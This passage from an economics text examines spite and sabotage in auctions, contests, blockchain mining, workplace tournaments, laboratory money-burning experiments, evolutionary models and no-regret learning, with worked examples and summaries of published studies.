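For two bidders with values uniform from 0 to 1, Aradhye and colleagues' recursion gives best prices of 5/8 for the first bidder and 1/2 for the second. Revenue is 25/64 (about 0.39), more than the 1/3 from a second-price auction between selfish bidders. But the item stays unsold 31% of the time, and total surplus falls from 0.67 to 0.54. With ten bidders, revenue is 0.74, compared with 0.82 from a second-price auction. The loss disappears as the number of bidders grows, because someone will almost certainly accept a price close to 1.

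Auctions of several different items are harder to protect from spite. A bidder who is indifferent between two items can claim to want the one her rival prefers without lowering her own payoff. Aradhye and colleagues find a solution for identical items when each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The seller offers the items one at a time, with a fixed price for each bidder.

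Threshold mechanisms are guaranteed to prevent only harm that costs the spiteful player nothing, but they also limit costly spite. Suppose Ruth has θ = 1 and is first in line at a price of 5/8, and Carl, who is selfish, is next at a price of 1/2. If she refuses, Carl's expected surplus is 1/8, so she buys whenever her value is above 1/2 instead of 5/8. This lowers Carl's expected surplus by a fifth, from 5/64 to 4/64, whereas her spite lowered it by three quarters in the second-price auction. If the seller puts Ruth last in line, she can't hurt Carl.

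## When is harming a rival simply selfish?

A worker who hides information from a colleague may dislike him, or she may want a promotion they are both seeking. Her motive matters for welfare, but it can't be inferred from the action alone, and the same is true of bids in an auction.

### One level of effort, three motives

Suppose Ruth and Carl compete for a prize worth 100 in a lottery contest, where each player's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. If Ruth spends x and Carl spends y, whatever she adds to her own chance she takes from his. At spite rate θ, her utility is therefore

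(1 + θ) × 100x/(x + y) − x + θy − 100θ.

Ruth controls only x, which doesn't appear in the last two terms, so she spends as much as a selfish player would for a prize worth 1 + θ times as much. This holds for any number of contestants, because any increase in her chance of winning lowers the others' combined chance by the same amount.

A player who values the prize at V does best when V times her rival's effort equals the square of the total effort. As before, two selfish players each spend a quarter of the prize, here 25, and earn the same amount. At θ = 1, Ruth acts as if the prize were worth 200, so

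200y = (x + y)² = 100x.

So x is twice y, which gives x = 44.4 and y = 22.2. As found earlier, Ruth earns 2/9 of the prize, or 22.2, and Carl earns 1/9, or 11.1.

A selfish Ruth would also spend 44.4 if the prize were worth 200 to her, or if effort cost her half as much as it costs Carl.

| Why Ruth spends 44.4 | Ruth's payoff | Carl's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a spite rate of 1 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
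| The prize is worth 200 to her | 88.9 | 11.1 | 100 |
| Effort costs her half as much | 44.4 | 11.1 | 55.6 |

Carl does equally badly whether Ruth is spiteful, has a better use for the prize, or has a cheaper way to compete for it. Two ordinary selfish players would earn 50 between them. The total falls below that if Ruth is spiteful and rises above it in the other two cases.

We could separate spite from the other two motives by replacing Carl with a machine that always spends 22.2 and has no payoff for Ruth to reduce. A spiteful Ruth would cut her effort to 24.9, the selfish best response for a prize of 100. With either of the other motives, she would still spend 44.4.

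### Griefing among miners

Ruth can also hurt Carl by spending more than her best response. If both spend 25 and she then raises her spending to 30, her chance of winning rises to 30/55, and she earns 54.5 − 30 = 24.5. Carl earns 45.5 − 25 = 20.5. She gives up about 0.45 to reduce his payoff by about 4.5, a damage ratio of 10.

Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues (2021), in *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies*, do this calculation for cryptocurrency miners. Miners run computers to maintain a blockchain, and each receives a share of the new coins and fees equal to her share of the computing power, so mining is a lottery contest. With n miners who have equal costs, the ratio when one of them spends more than in equilibrium is

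griefing factor = total revenue × (n − 1)/n ÷ (extra spending).

For Ruth and Carl this is 50 divided by the extra spending.

| Extra spending | Ruth loses | Carl loses | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 500 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 25 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

A small increase barely lowers Ruth's payoff because she starts at her best response, while Carl's loss grows roughly in proportion to the increase. The ratio of his loss to hers therefore has no upper limit, but it is highest when the harm is trivial. Cheung and colleagues see this as a shortcoming of the measure and suggest combining it with the size of the loss.

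Cheung and colleagues also find the only spending levels at which no miner can make another lose more than she loses herself. Each miner spends n/(n − 1) times the equilibrium amount. Ruth and Carl would each spend 50 and earn nothing, as they would if both had a spite rate of 1. Cheung and colleagues argue that a miner who loses less than her rivals is more likely to survive in the long term, without assuming that miners enjoy harming each other.

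A selfish Ruth might reason the same way. If she spent 100, Carl's best response would be to spend nothing, and she would only break even, giving up the 25 she could have earned in that round. But if Carl then left for good, she could win the whole prize in every later round for almost no effort.

When miners overspend on computing power, the network's users may benefit, because the blockchain becomes harder to attack. Cheung and colleagues distinguish overspending from sabotage for this reason, though they warn that overspending also drives out weaker miners and concentrates power.

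### Pay gaps and sabotage

Sabotage lowers a rival's performance instead of raising one's own. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) uses it to explain why firms might want to keep pay fairly equal. Managers often say that equal pay reduces conflict, but it may also disappoint the best workers. Lazear showed that when pay depends on relative performance, narrowing the pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour, and that some narrowing is efficient.

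Suppose two workers compete for a promotion. Each worker's measured output is her effort minus her rival's sabotage, plus luck. When the two are nearly tied, one more unit of effort or sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the winner is paid 1,000 more than the loser, that unit is worth 10 to her. Effort e costs her e²/2, and sabotage s costs her 10s + s²/4. She increases each until the next unit would cost as much as it is worth.

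| Pay gap | Effort | Sabotage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Widening the gap in rewards raises output until the gap reaches 1,000. Beyond that, sabotage becomes worthwhile and grows faster than effort, so a firm that cares about output should narrow the gap to 1,000. With different costs of effort and sabotage, the extra effort could outweigh the extra sabotage.

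These workers are entirely selfish. If both had a spite rate of 1, a gap of 750 would have the same effect as 1,500 does here, because each would also value the other losing the promotion. A manager who found sabotage at a gap of 750 could conclude that the workers were spiteful only if she knew what they gave up to sabotage each other.

Sabotage can also take time away from useful work. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) models a worker's cost as depending only on the sum of her effort and sabotage. The option to sabotage leaves this sum unchanged, so every unit of sabotage replaces a unit of effort. Output falls both because each worker does less and because her rival damages what she does. If each worker's total is 10 and 3 of it goes on sabotage, output per worker is 7 − 3 = 4 instead of 10.

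In *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, Dugar and Kamei (2025) tested Lazear's argument with professional vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. Small groups competed under pay schemes with the same total prize money but different gaps between the winner and the rest. Each worker tried two schemes and then chose one for a final round. In some sessions an impartial expert judged the work, and in others the workers judged each other, so they could undercount a rival's output or mark down its quality.

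When the expert judged their work, workers packed more as the prize gap widened, though less carefully, and nearly all of them chose the wider gap. When they judged each other, sabotage rose sharply with the gap and wiped out the gains in output. Most chose the more equal scheme, and they still avoided the wide gap when Dugar and Kamei raised the total prize money. A general dislike of unequal pay can't explain this choice, since similar workers preferred the wider gap when the expert judged them.

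Firms can also choose candidates who have little opportunity to harm each other. According to Amegashie, Lazear documented that before its break-up the American telephone company AT&T usually picked its president from a subsidiary rather than from head office, where there seemed to be more sabotage.

### Why sabotage fades in a crowd

When Ruth sabotages one of many rivals, the others benefit too. Konrad (2000) concludes in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* that sabotage is therefore a "small number" phenomenon.

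Suppose Ruth can halve one rival's effort in the lottery contest with a prize of 100. If Carl is her only rival, his effort falls from 25 to 12.5 and her chance of winning rises from 50% to 66.7%, which is worth 16.7 to her. With ten contestants, each spends 9 in equilibrium. Halving Carl's effort to 4.5 lowers his chance from 10% to 5.3%, but Ruth shares what he loses with the eight other contestants, so her chance rises only to 10.5%, which is worth 0.53 to her.

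If Ruth were equally spiteful towards all her rivals, the result wouldn't change much. Carl loses 4.7, but the eight other rivals gain 4.2 between them, so her rivals as a group lose only the 0.53 that she gains. At θ = 1, she would pay up to 1.05 to sabotage Carl. If she disliked only him, with the same θ, she would pay up to 5.3. So persistent sabotage of one contestant in a large field suggests a personal grudge, unless the sabotage is almost free or the victim is an unusually strong rival.

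The argument doesn't apply when one act harms every rival. In a 2008 experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, sabotage lowered the output of all opponents, and the amount of sabotage did not depend on the number of contestants. The argument also doesn't apply to overspending in the lottery contest, where all of Ruth's gain comes out of the others' payoffs, however many there are.

When rivals differ in ability, the strongest is usually the best target for sabotage. Amegashie reports that Chen and Münster both found this in their models. Able people may therefore leave the contest to weaker candidates. Competition between teams can reverse the pattern. In Gürtler's model, sabotage does the most damage when it hits the other team's weakest members, because their contributions matter most at the margin.

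Sabotage doesn't always reduce welfare. Lobbyists who compete for a government favour may produce nothing useful, so less is wasted if fear of sabotage discourages them from spending. But Konrad finds that the possibility of sabotage may also increase their spending.

### How to tell the motives apart

Changing what a saboteur loses by sabotaging is a poor test of motive. Amegashie describes a study by Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter of 1,422 fights at judo world championships. A 2009 rule change reduced what fighters lost by breaking up an opponent's attack in an unsporting way, and they did it much more often. This fits selfish sabotage, but a fighter with a finite spite rate would also do it more often. A better test changes what the saboteur stands to gain and keeps the harm to the victim the same.

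*Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) came close to this with 38 million ratings made by 75,000 people over ten years on Threadless, a website where people submit designs and rate each other's entries. Most members didn't enter every contest, so the same person rated designs as a competitor in some weeks and as an outsider in others. Selfish players have a reason to rate unfairly only in the weeks when they compete.

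Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, with a strong design deserving 0.8 and a weak one 0.4. An unfair zero takes 0.8 from the strong design but only 0.4 from the weak one, so sabotage works best against strong rivals. Rating one's own entry 1 adds 0.2 to the strong design and 0.6 to the weak one, so weaker contestants have more to gain from promoting themselves.

Riedl and colleagues found that less skilled members promoted themselves, while more skilled members sabotaged their closest competitors. The skilled members were also lenient towards people who posed no threat, whom a generally spiteful rater would have marked down too. Selfishness doesn't fully explain this leniency either, since a selfish rater gains nothing from being generous. Riedl and colleagues suggest that being kind to some people helps members justify being unfair to others.

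Sabotage also made less skilled victims less likely to enter later contests, but highly skilled victims more likely to.

Selfish motives can't account for all sabotage. *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory* (Engel and Simon, 2025) reports an online experiment in which pairs of anonymous participants counted ones and zeros in tables. Some could pay to add to their partner's recorded time, which could be profitable when the faster player won a bonus. In another version there was no bonus, and neither player would learn how the other had done. Almost a quarter of participants still paid to sabotage their partner. A second study, which tested whether participants understood the instructions, produced the same result.

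This suggests that some of the sabotage in ordinary contests would happen even if it weren't profitable. Moral costs, however, reduce sabotage. In the laboratory experiment in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009), both effort and sabotage rose with the pay gap, as Lazear's argument predicts. But subjects sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage", which would make no difference to someone who cared only about money.

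### When a rival's win does real harm

Suppose Ruth values an item at 10 and would lose 6 if Carl got it, perhaps because he would use it to take her customers. Carl values it at 12 and loses nothing if Ruth gets it. In a second-price auction, winning at price p gives Ruth 10 − p and losing gives her −6, so she prefers to win at any price below 16. She bids 16, Carl bids 12, and she wins at a price of 12. Her payoff is −2, compared with −6 if she had lost.

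Now suppose Ruth faces no such loss but has a spite rate of 1. If she thinks Carl's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 22, she again bids 16, halfway between her value and 22. She again wins, pays 12 and ends up with −2. Carl gets nothing and the seller gets 12, so the total is 10 in both cases. If Carl had won, the total would have been 12 − 6 = 6 with the loss and 12 without it. Ruth's bid therefore raises total welfare by 4 if she fears a real loss and lowers it by 2 if she is spiteful.

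If she knew that Carl's value was 12, she would still outbid him to avoid the real loss. If she were spiteful instead, she would bid just under 12, so that he won and gained almost nothing.

The total of 6 leaves out Carl's customers. If Ruth would lose 6 because Carl used a patent to offer lower prices, his customers would gain, and total welfare might be higher if he won.

A bidder who fears a rival's win values the item differently depending on who else might win it. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, trace many of the unusual features of such auctions to this dependence. For example, a bidder may do best by staying away, as they had already found in *Strategic nonparticipation* (1996). Suppose Dan values the item at only 5 but would lose 10 if Carl got it. Dan would then bid up to 15 to stop Carl. If Ruth stays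 out, Dan wins at 12 and she ends up with 0, instead of the −2 she would get by taking part. As with sabotage in a large contest, whoever stops Carl bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with others.

A seller can exploit these fears. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Neither the United States nor Russia needed the weapons, but both feared that they would spread to other countries that wanted them. Ukraine agreed to give them up and received large payments from both, including $350 million in economic aid from the United States in 1994 and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons.

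Jehiel and colleagues work out how a seller can earn the most when everyone knows how much each buyer values the item and how much each would be harmed if a rival got it. Suppose two buyers each value an item at 10 and would each lose 15 if the other got it. In a second-price auction, both bid 25. The winner pays 25 for an item worth 10 and the loser suffers a harm of 15, so each ends up with −15. The seller earns 25, so the three payoffs add up to −5.

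The seller can do better by asking each buyer for just under 15 in return for not selling. If only one refuses, she sells the item to the other for slightly less than it is worth to him. The buyers would be better off if both refused, since nobody would pay and nobody would get the item. But each gains slightly by accepting, whatever the other does. So both accept, the seller keeps the item and earns almost 30, and the total payoff is 0.

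In general, the seller keeps the item if every buyer would do more harm to the others than the item is worth to that buyer. Otherwise she sells it to the buyer whose value exceeds that harm by the most. This gives the highest total payoff, although the buyers may end up worse off than if there had been no seller. The seller who made Ruth pay $101 for nothing needed a spiteful buyer, but here the losses are material, so the threat also works on selfish buyers if they believe the seller would carry it out.

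The result changes when each buyer alone knows how much harm he would do. That harm doesn't affect what he is willing to pay, so the seller can't infer it from his bid and has to rely on the average harm. She may then sell to an unusually dangerous buyer when she ought to keep the item, or hold out for a high price and fail to sell to a harmless one.

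## Do people pay to make others lose, and why would that last?

Almost a quarter of Engel and Simon's participants paid to sabotage a partner when there was no bonus to win. For about 25 years, economists have studied this behaviour with simpler experiments. They give people money, let them pay to destroy somebody else's, and vary the price. A person's spite rate is the most she would pay, in dollars, to destroy one dollar of someone else's money purely because she wants them to have less. Someone who pays 25 cents for that reason has a spite rate of at least 0.25.

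### Paying to burn money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested this with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. The players first gambled with money from the experimenters. Two in each group got more to gamble with, plus a gift, because their surnames came first in the alphabet. These two entered the last stage with about £11 each, and the other two with about £6. Everyone could then anonymously destroy any part of the others' money, paying 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

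62.5% of the players destroyed some of the others' money, and the average player lost nearly half of his money. Players destroyed about as much at a price of 10 pence as at 2 pence, but 44% less at 25 pence. The share of players who destroyed any money was not linked to the price.

The θ formula does not fit these results well. Under the formula, a player burns only if her spite rate is above the price of destroying a pound. About the same share of players burned at 2 pence as at 25 pence, so almost nobody would have had a rate between 0.02 and 0.25. A player with a high enough rate would also destroy all she could afford to, because every pound destroyed is worth the same to her. Each player faced three possible burners, so most players would then have lost everything.

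A possible flaw in the experiment is that no balance could fall below zero, so a player who expected to lose everything could burn others' money for free. About a quarter of the players did end up with nothing, but the share was nearly the same among burners and non-burners.

Players also had to guess what the others would do to them. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed this worry by carrying out only one player's decision, picked at random after everyone had chosen. Almost half the players still burned, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings.

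Levine had already used other researchers' experiments to estimate how spiteful people are. In one of these, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Refusing an offer of $2 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so a spite rate above 1/4 would explain the refusal. Levine estimated that about a fifth of people have a spite rate near 0.9, about half have one near 0.2, and the rest are mildly altruistic. In his model, a person's spite rate also rises if she believes the other player is spiteful.

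Zizzo and Oswald calculate that up to 86% of people could burn others' money under Levine's estimates, which is consistent with the 62.5% who did. Two other estimates, which assume less spite, allow at most 7% and 34.5%, which is too few. But Levine's estimates fit the response to price less well. Someone with a spite rate of 0.2 should burn when destroying a pound costs 10 pence and stop when it costs 25, unless she thinks badly of the others, yet the share of burners did not drop between those prices.

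Such estimates can also change sign between groups of players, from altruism to spite. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. Researchers had used altruism to explain earlier results from an asymmetric version of this game, but *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* finds that spite describes its own players better.

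### Harm that costs nothing

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, had 40 students at Tilburg University rate magazine advertisements for pay. The students were in anonymous pairs, and after each round each could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. In the open version, the partner could see exactly how much the other student had destroyed. In the hidden version, the partner could also lose a random amount of up to €1.60, and so usually couldn't tell whether the other student was to blame.

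Students destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Because destroying cost them nothing, these figures are only an upper bound on how often people had a spite rate above zero, and they don't measure how high it was. In a later experiment by Abbink and Herrmann (2011), players met only once and could pay one unit to destroy five, which requires a spite rate of at least 0.2 if spite is the motive. Jeon and Mago's (2026) review of these experiments, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, reports that about 26% paid when they could hide it and 10% when they couldn't.

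*Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) studied free harm in an auction. Bidders learned the highest opening bid and could then revise their own, so a bidder who no longer wanted to win could still push up the price the winner paid. Most people behaved consistently from round to round, either leaving the price alone or raising it as far as they could. This time the θ formula fits, because when harm costs nothing, any positive rate calls for the greatest possible harm.

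High bids would be weak evidence of spite on their own, because people also overbid by mistake or because they enjoy winning. For this reason, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) left second-price auctions out of their survey, *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*. This is less of a problem for Kimbrough and Reiss, whose bidders already knew what they would have to beat. Some of these bidders might have just raised their bids to their true values, but the final bids didn't follow that pattern.

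Karakostas and colleagues pooled 95 other studies with 24,086 participants. People destroyed something in about 30% of the cases where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum. In the 51 studies of games like those above, people destroyed less often when they had to pay, but cost had no clear effect on how much they destroyed. The survey only compares free harm with costly harm, so it doesn't show how destruction varies with the price. Published studies report, if anything, less destruction than unpublished ones, so a bias toward publishing striking results doesn't explain the numbers.

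### Envy, fear or boredom?

Much of the burning in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment was aimed at the rich. Among the burners who had started behind, 81% destroyed at least as much of a richer player's money as of a poorer player's. They especially targeted money that others had received as an undeserved gift. This looks more like anger at an unfair advantage than a general wish to see others lose.

To test whether envy explains why people destroy others' money, Abbink and Sadrieh gave partners the same expected earnings. Students who had earned little in a round destroyed no more than the others. *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* finds that people destroy more when they are ahead than when they are behind, the opposite of what envy predicts. The pattern reverses when the same choice is described as creating money for the other person instead of destroying it. How spiteful people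 are therefore seems to depend partly on how the experimenter describes the choice.

A more serious objection is that a player may destroy her partner's money out of fear that he will destroy hers. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, designed an experiment to separate the motives. Their 300 students could burn half of a partner's money for free. They said what they would do if they knew that the partner had burned theirs, and if they knew that he hadn't. They could also burn the money of a richer person who had no decision to make.

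| Behaviour | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Never burned | 45.3% |
| Burned only in return for burning | 45% |
| Burned in return, and also burned the richer person's money | 6% |
| Always burned | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent | 2% |

Only five students were spiteful, meaning they burned regardless of what their partner did. In the ordinary version of the game, where partners chose at the same time, 8.6% burned, and the five spiteful students made up about a fifth of them. Hiding made no difference, although the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a gap as large as Abbink and Herrmann's.

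Another way to remove fear is to let only one player do harm. The results collected by Jeon and Mago vary. Simunovic and colleagues (2013) found that about half of players attacked when both could, but only 4% did when the other was defenceless. In a similar game by Abbink and de Haan (2014), the rate fell from 77.8% to zero. But Kessler and colleagues (2012) found that 15.5% still destroyed, and Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago (2026) found that 11% did among more than 400 Americans. Abbink and de Haan's players had to pay for an attack and the Americans did not, which may explain part of the difference. So fear accounts for much of the destruction when both sides can attack, and the share of people who harm a harmless stranger is between zero and about 15%.

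In public goods experiments, some players pay to punish those who contributed, which is hard to explain as retaliation. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *When Reciprocity is not Enough*, show that in their version of such a game a well-known model of reciprocity can't produce this behaviour, but a model with spite can. In the experiment that prompted their work, each unit spent on punishment took three from the victim, so spite is enough to explain the punishment if a player values each unit the victim loses at more than a third of a unit of their own.

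Subjects may also destroy money because they suspect that the experimenter wants them to. Abbink and Sadrieh hid the choice inside a longer task of rating advertisements, and Staněk and colleagues had their students play a different game first. Vorlaufer (2019), whose experiment Jeon and Mago describe, varied who could identify the 480 participants in rural Namibia. Of those who had to tell the experimenter their choice in person, 15.8% destroyed money. The rate was 29.8% when only the other participants couldn't identify them, and 19.4% when the experimenter couldn't either. The drop from 29.8% to 19.4% is consistent with some wish to please the experimenter, but almost a fifth still destroyed money when the experimenter couldn't identify them.

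The simplest objection is that people destroy because there is nothing else to do. Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer tested this in *What Drives Destruction?* (2020). Destruction fell almost to zero when they gave subjects another activity alongside the game, and also when they described the money as joint property. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* let participants help as well as harm, and 8% of choices were spiteful while 66% were altruistic. Karakostas and colleagues reply that boredom can't explain why the same game produces more destruction under some conditions than others. That reply supports comparing versions of a game, but not treating a single rate of destruction as a measure of how spiteful people are.

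Studies still disagree about motives. Sanjaya (2023) reviewed 46 studies in *Antisocial behavior in experiments* and identified reducing inequality and pure spite as the main motives, whereas Staněk and colleagues find mostly reciprocity. Their design is better suited to the question because it records how each person responds to each of the partner's two possible choices.

### Getting ahead in a small population

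Spite needs an explanation even if only a few people are spiteful, because they give up money that others keep. If people copy whoever earns most, spite should die out. In a small population, however, a person can get ahead by reducing what the others earn.

Schaffer worked this out in 1988. Suppose that all n members of a population behave the same way, until one tries something new. The new behaviour spreads if she earns more than the others do, even if she earns less than she did before. Her lead over the others' average is

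(her own payoff) − (the others' total payoff)/(n − 1).

This is the θ formula with θ = 1/(n − 1). The old behaviour is stable if no change would give her a positive lead. Her lead is zero when she behaves like everyone else, so a stable behaviour must be her best choice at this spite rate. Behaviour that is stable in Schaffer's sense is therefore an equilibrium among players with spite rate 1/(n − 1), even if no one in the population feels any spite. The rate is 1 in a population of two, 1/4 in a population of five and 1/100 in a population of 101. It stays the same if members meet only in pairs, because n counts the whole population.

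The two firms that face a price of 120 − q1 − q2 show how harmful this can be. If both have a spite rate of 1, each produces 60 and earns nothing, as shown earlier. Two selfish firms each produce 40 and earn 1600. If one of them raised its output to 50, the price would fall to 30, and that firm would earn 1500, which is less than before but more than its rival's 1200. If both produced 60 and one cut back to 50, both would gain, but the firm that cut back would earn 500 and its rival 600.

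Vega-Redondo (1997) showed that imitation has the same effect with any number of firms. In his model, firms copy the output of the most profitable firm and occasionally experiment. When the price is above cost, the firm that sells most earns most, so the others copy it and output rises until the price equals cost. Economists usually expect this outcome only with many competitors. Schaffer's rate gives the same answer. If n firms have spite rate θ and each produces q in equilibrium, the price in the example is

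q × [1 − θ(n − 1)],

which is zero at θ = 1/(n − 1). Five selfish firms would produce 20 each and earn 400 each, whereas at a spite rate of 1/4 they produce 24 each and earn nothing.

Larger populations can also favour spite if people compare themselves only with those they meet. In a model by Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), described in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024), a strategy grows in proportion to the average gap between its own payoff and its opponent's. This amounts to a spite rate of 1 at any population size.

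Some evidence suggests that people become more spiteful when relative success matters more. Prediger and colleagues (2014), also in Jeon and Mago's review, compared herders in southern Namibia whose conditions were similar except for the quality of their land. In areas with poorer land, 40% paid to destroy a stranger's money, against 23% in areas with better land. Children seem to learn to recognise when relative success counts. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) reports evidence, which it describes as not strong, that young children tend to maximise their own payoff even in games that reward being ahead, while older ones adjust to the game. In *Spiteful Strategies*, d'Almeida (2014) had Portuguese schoolchildren choose between more for themselves and a lead over a classmate. They began to choose the lead more often at about age eight.

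### Spite in biology

Biologists face the same puzzle, with offspring in place of money. Hamilton (1970) described spite as harming oneself in order to harm another more. Genes for an act that costs the actor c and the victim D can spread if

−r × D > c,

where r is the relatedness between the two. It is positive if the victim is more likely than an average member of the population to share the actor's genes, and negative if the victim is less likely to. So −r has the role of the spite rate. Some bacteria, for example, burst and release a toxin that kills competing strains, while close relatives carry a gene that protects them.

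Hamilton's condition implies Schaffer's rate. Relatedness averages zero over the whole population, including the actor, whose relatedness to itself is 1. The average over the other n − 1 members is therefore −1/(n − 1). In a large population this is almost zero, so selection doesn't favor indiscriminate spite, and a spiteful animal has to target victims genetically unlike itself.

*The Evolution of Fairness Through Spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) applies this idea to the ultimatum game. Its spiteful players make low offers but refuse low offers from others. When two of them meet, each refuses the other's offer and both get nothing. They therefore do best when they mostly meet players who behave differently, and spite can then spread.

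Spite also makes fair offers more likely to evolve. Suppose players in the ultimatum game are splitting $10 and offer either $5 or $2. A fair offer always earns the proposer $5. A low offer earns $8 if it is accepted and nothing if it is refused, so it does worse on average once more than 3/8 of the people who receive it refuse. Spiteful players make some of these refusals. Forber and Smead note that this route to fairness has a drawback, since spite evolves too.

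### When spite leaves both players better off

Stable behaviour leaves the two firms with no profit. In other games, it can give both players higher payoffs than the Nash equilibrium does, even when there is only one equilibrium and only one stable strategy. Researchers published examples in 2016, and the small game below is another. Ruth's payoff comes first.

| | Carl: A | Carl: B | Carl: C |
|---|---|---|---|
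| **Ruth: A** | 2, 2 | 10, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Ruth: B** | 1, 10 | 7, 7 | 7, 8 |
| **Ruth: C** | 1, 0 | 8, 7 | 3, 3 |

Selfish players both choose A and get 2. A coin toss between A and B earns more on average than C whatever the other player does (1.5 versus 1, 8.5 versus 8, and 3.5 versus 3), so neither chooses C. Once C is ruled out, A always earns more than B.

With a spite rate of 1, Schaffer's rate for a population of two, each player cares only about the gap between the two payoffs. When both play A, either can get ahead by switching to C, which lowers the switcher's payoff by 1 and the other's by 2. When both play C, neither can get ahead by switching. Ruth could raise her payoff from 3 to 7 by switching to B, but that would raise Carl's from 3 to 8, so she stays with C and both get 3.

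A selfish Ruth would take the 7. Carl would then gain by switching to A, which gives him 10 and leaves her with 1, and she would switch to A too. Spite keeps the players at C because it makes Ruth refuse a gain that would benefit Carl even more.

This is consistent with Milchtaich's result that mutual spite can't raise payoffs while the equilibrium stays stable as spite gradually increases. Here the players don't move gradually. They stay at A if they share a spite rate below 1/2, and C becomes an equilibrium only at 0.8. By Levine's estimate, about one person in five is that spiteful, so two strangers would both be that spiteful only about 4% of the time.

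## What can be guaranteed whatever the spiteful player does?

To predict an equilibrium, the players must know how spiteful Ruth is, or at least how likely each spite rate is. Carl may not know whether she is spiteful, purely malicious or just careless. A guarantee against a Byzantine player, who may do anything, holds for every spite rate.

Carl can always play safe and get his security value, but then he earns no more if Ruth turns out to be harmless. In the project game, working alone earns him 3 every time, even if Ruth always joins. If they play repeatedly, he can do better by learning from what she does.

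### Learning without regret

Suppose Carl drives to work for 100 days, choosing between two roads each morning. His journeys average 35 minutes. With everyone else's behaviour held fixed, they would have averaged 32 minutes if he had taken the coast road every day and 38 if he had taken the inland road. His regret is 3 minutes, the difference between his average and that of the best single road in hindsight. A no-regret method of play makes this difference shrink to zero as the days pass, whatever the others do.

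Such a method has to involve chance. If Ruth can predict Carl's road and blocks it every morning, he never gets through, although one of the roads is open at least half the time. If he chooses at random, she has to guess. In a standard method called weighted majority, he starts with equal odds of taking each road and lowers a road's odds whenever Ruth blocks it.

Players in a Nash equilibrium have no regret, but players can also have no regret without being in one. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with sellers who keep moving. In the three-seller case, two squares have 100 tourists each, an alley has one, and tourists buy only where they are. The sellers rotate so that each day one stands in each place, and each sells an average of 67 souvenirs a day. A seller who always stood in the same square would have it to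 herself one day in three and share it on the others, for an average of 66.7, so none of them has any regret. But their positions are never a Nash equilibrium, because each day the seller in the alley sells one souvenir and would have sold 50 in a square.

A player without regret earns at least his security value in the long run, and more if the others leave him better options. In the project game, if Ruth always joined, Carl would learn to join too.

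However, regret ignores how Ruth would have reacted if Carl had behaved differently. Suppose she joins only if Carl joined the day before. If he always works alone, so does she, and he has no regret, because joining would have earned him 0 on any of those days. But if he had always joined, he would have earned 4 a day from the second day on.

### A share for every seller

Blum and colleagues prove their strongest guarantee for a game in which k sellers choose where to put their stands each day. Each of n tourists walks his own route and buys from the first stand he meets. Stands in the same place share their customers equally. A no-regret seller gets at least about n/(2k − 2) customers a day in the long run, however the other sellers behave. This is more than half of an equal share.

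| Sellers | Equal share of 1,000 tourists | Guaranteed to a no-regret seller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 333 | 250 |
| 5 | 200 | 125 |
| 11 | 91 | 50 |

Without Carl, the other k − 1 sellers would share all n tourists, an average of n/(k − 1) each. If he picks one of them at random and stands beside her, he gets at least half of her customers, so he gets at least n/(2k − 2) on average.

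But regret compares Carl's result with standing in one place every day, and Monday's good places may be bad on Tuesday. The proof deals with this by imagining the other sellers' Monday and Tuesday stands all open on the same day. There are 2k − 2 of them, so if Carl takes over one at random, he gets n/(2k − 2) customers on average. Half the time he takes a Monday stand. Closing the other Monday stands can only bring him more customers, and it leaves him in a Monday place against Tuesday's sellers. The other half of the time, closing the other Tuesday stands leaves him in a Tuesday place against Monday's sellers. The two combinations therefore average at least n/(2k − 2), even if one of them falls below it.

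If Carl had stood at a place drawn at random from the record of where the others stood, he would have earned at least n/(2k − 2) a day, averaged over all pairs of days. There must therefore be a single place where he would have averaged at least that much, and with a no-regret strategy he earns almost as much as he would have at the best single place.

The proof assumes nothing about the other sellers, so the guarantee holds even if they all conspire against Carl. It does require every tourist to buy from someone. This makes the game constant-sum, so Ruth's rivals as a group lose only what she gains. She could still try to ruin one of them for the benefit of the rest, but the guarantee limits how far she can succeed.

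### Half of what the group could do alone

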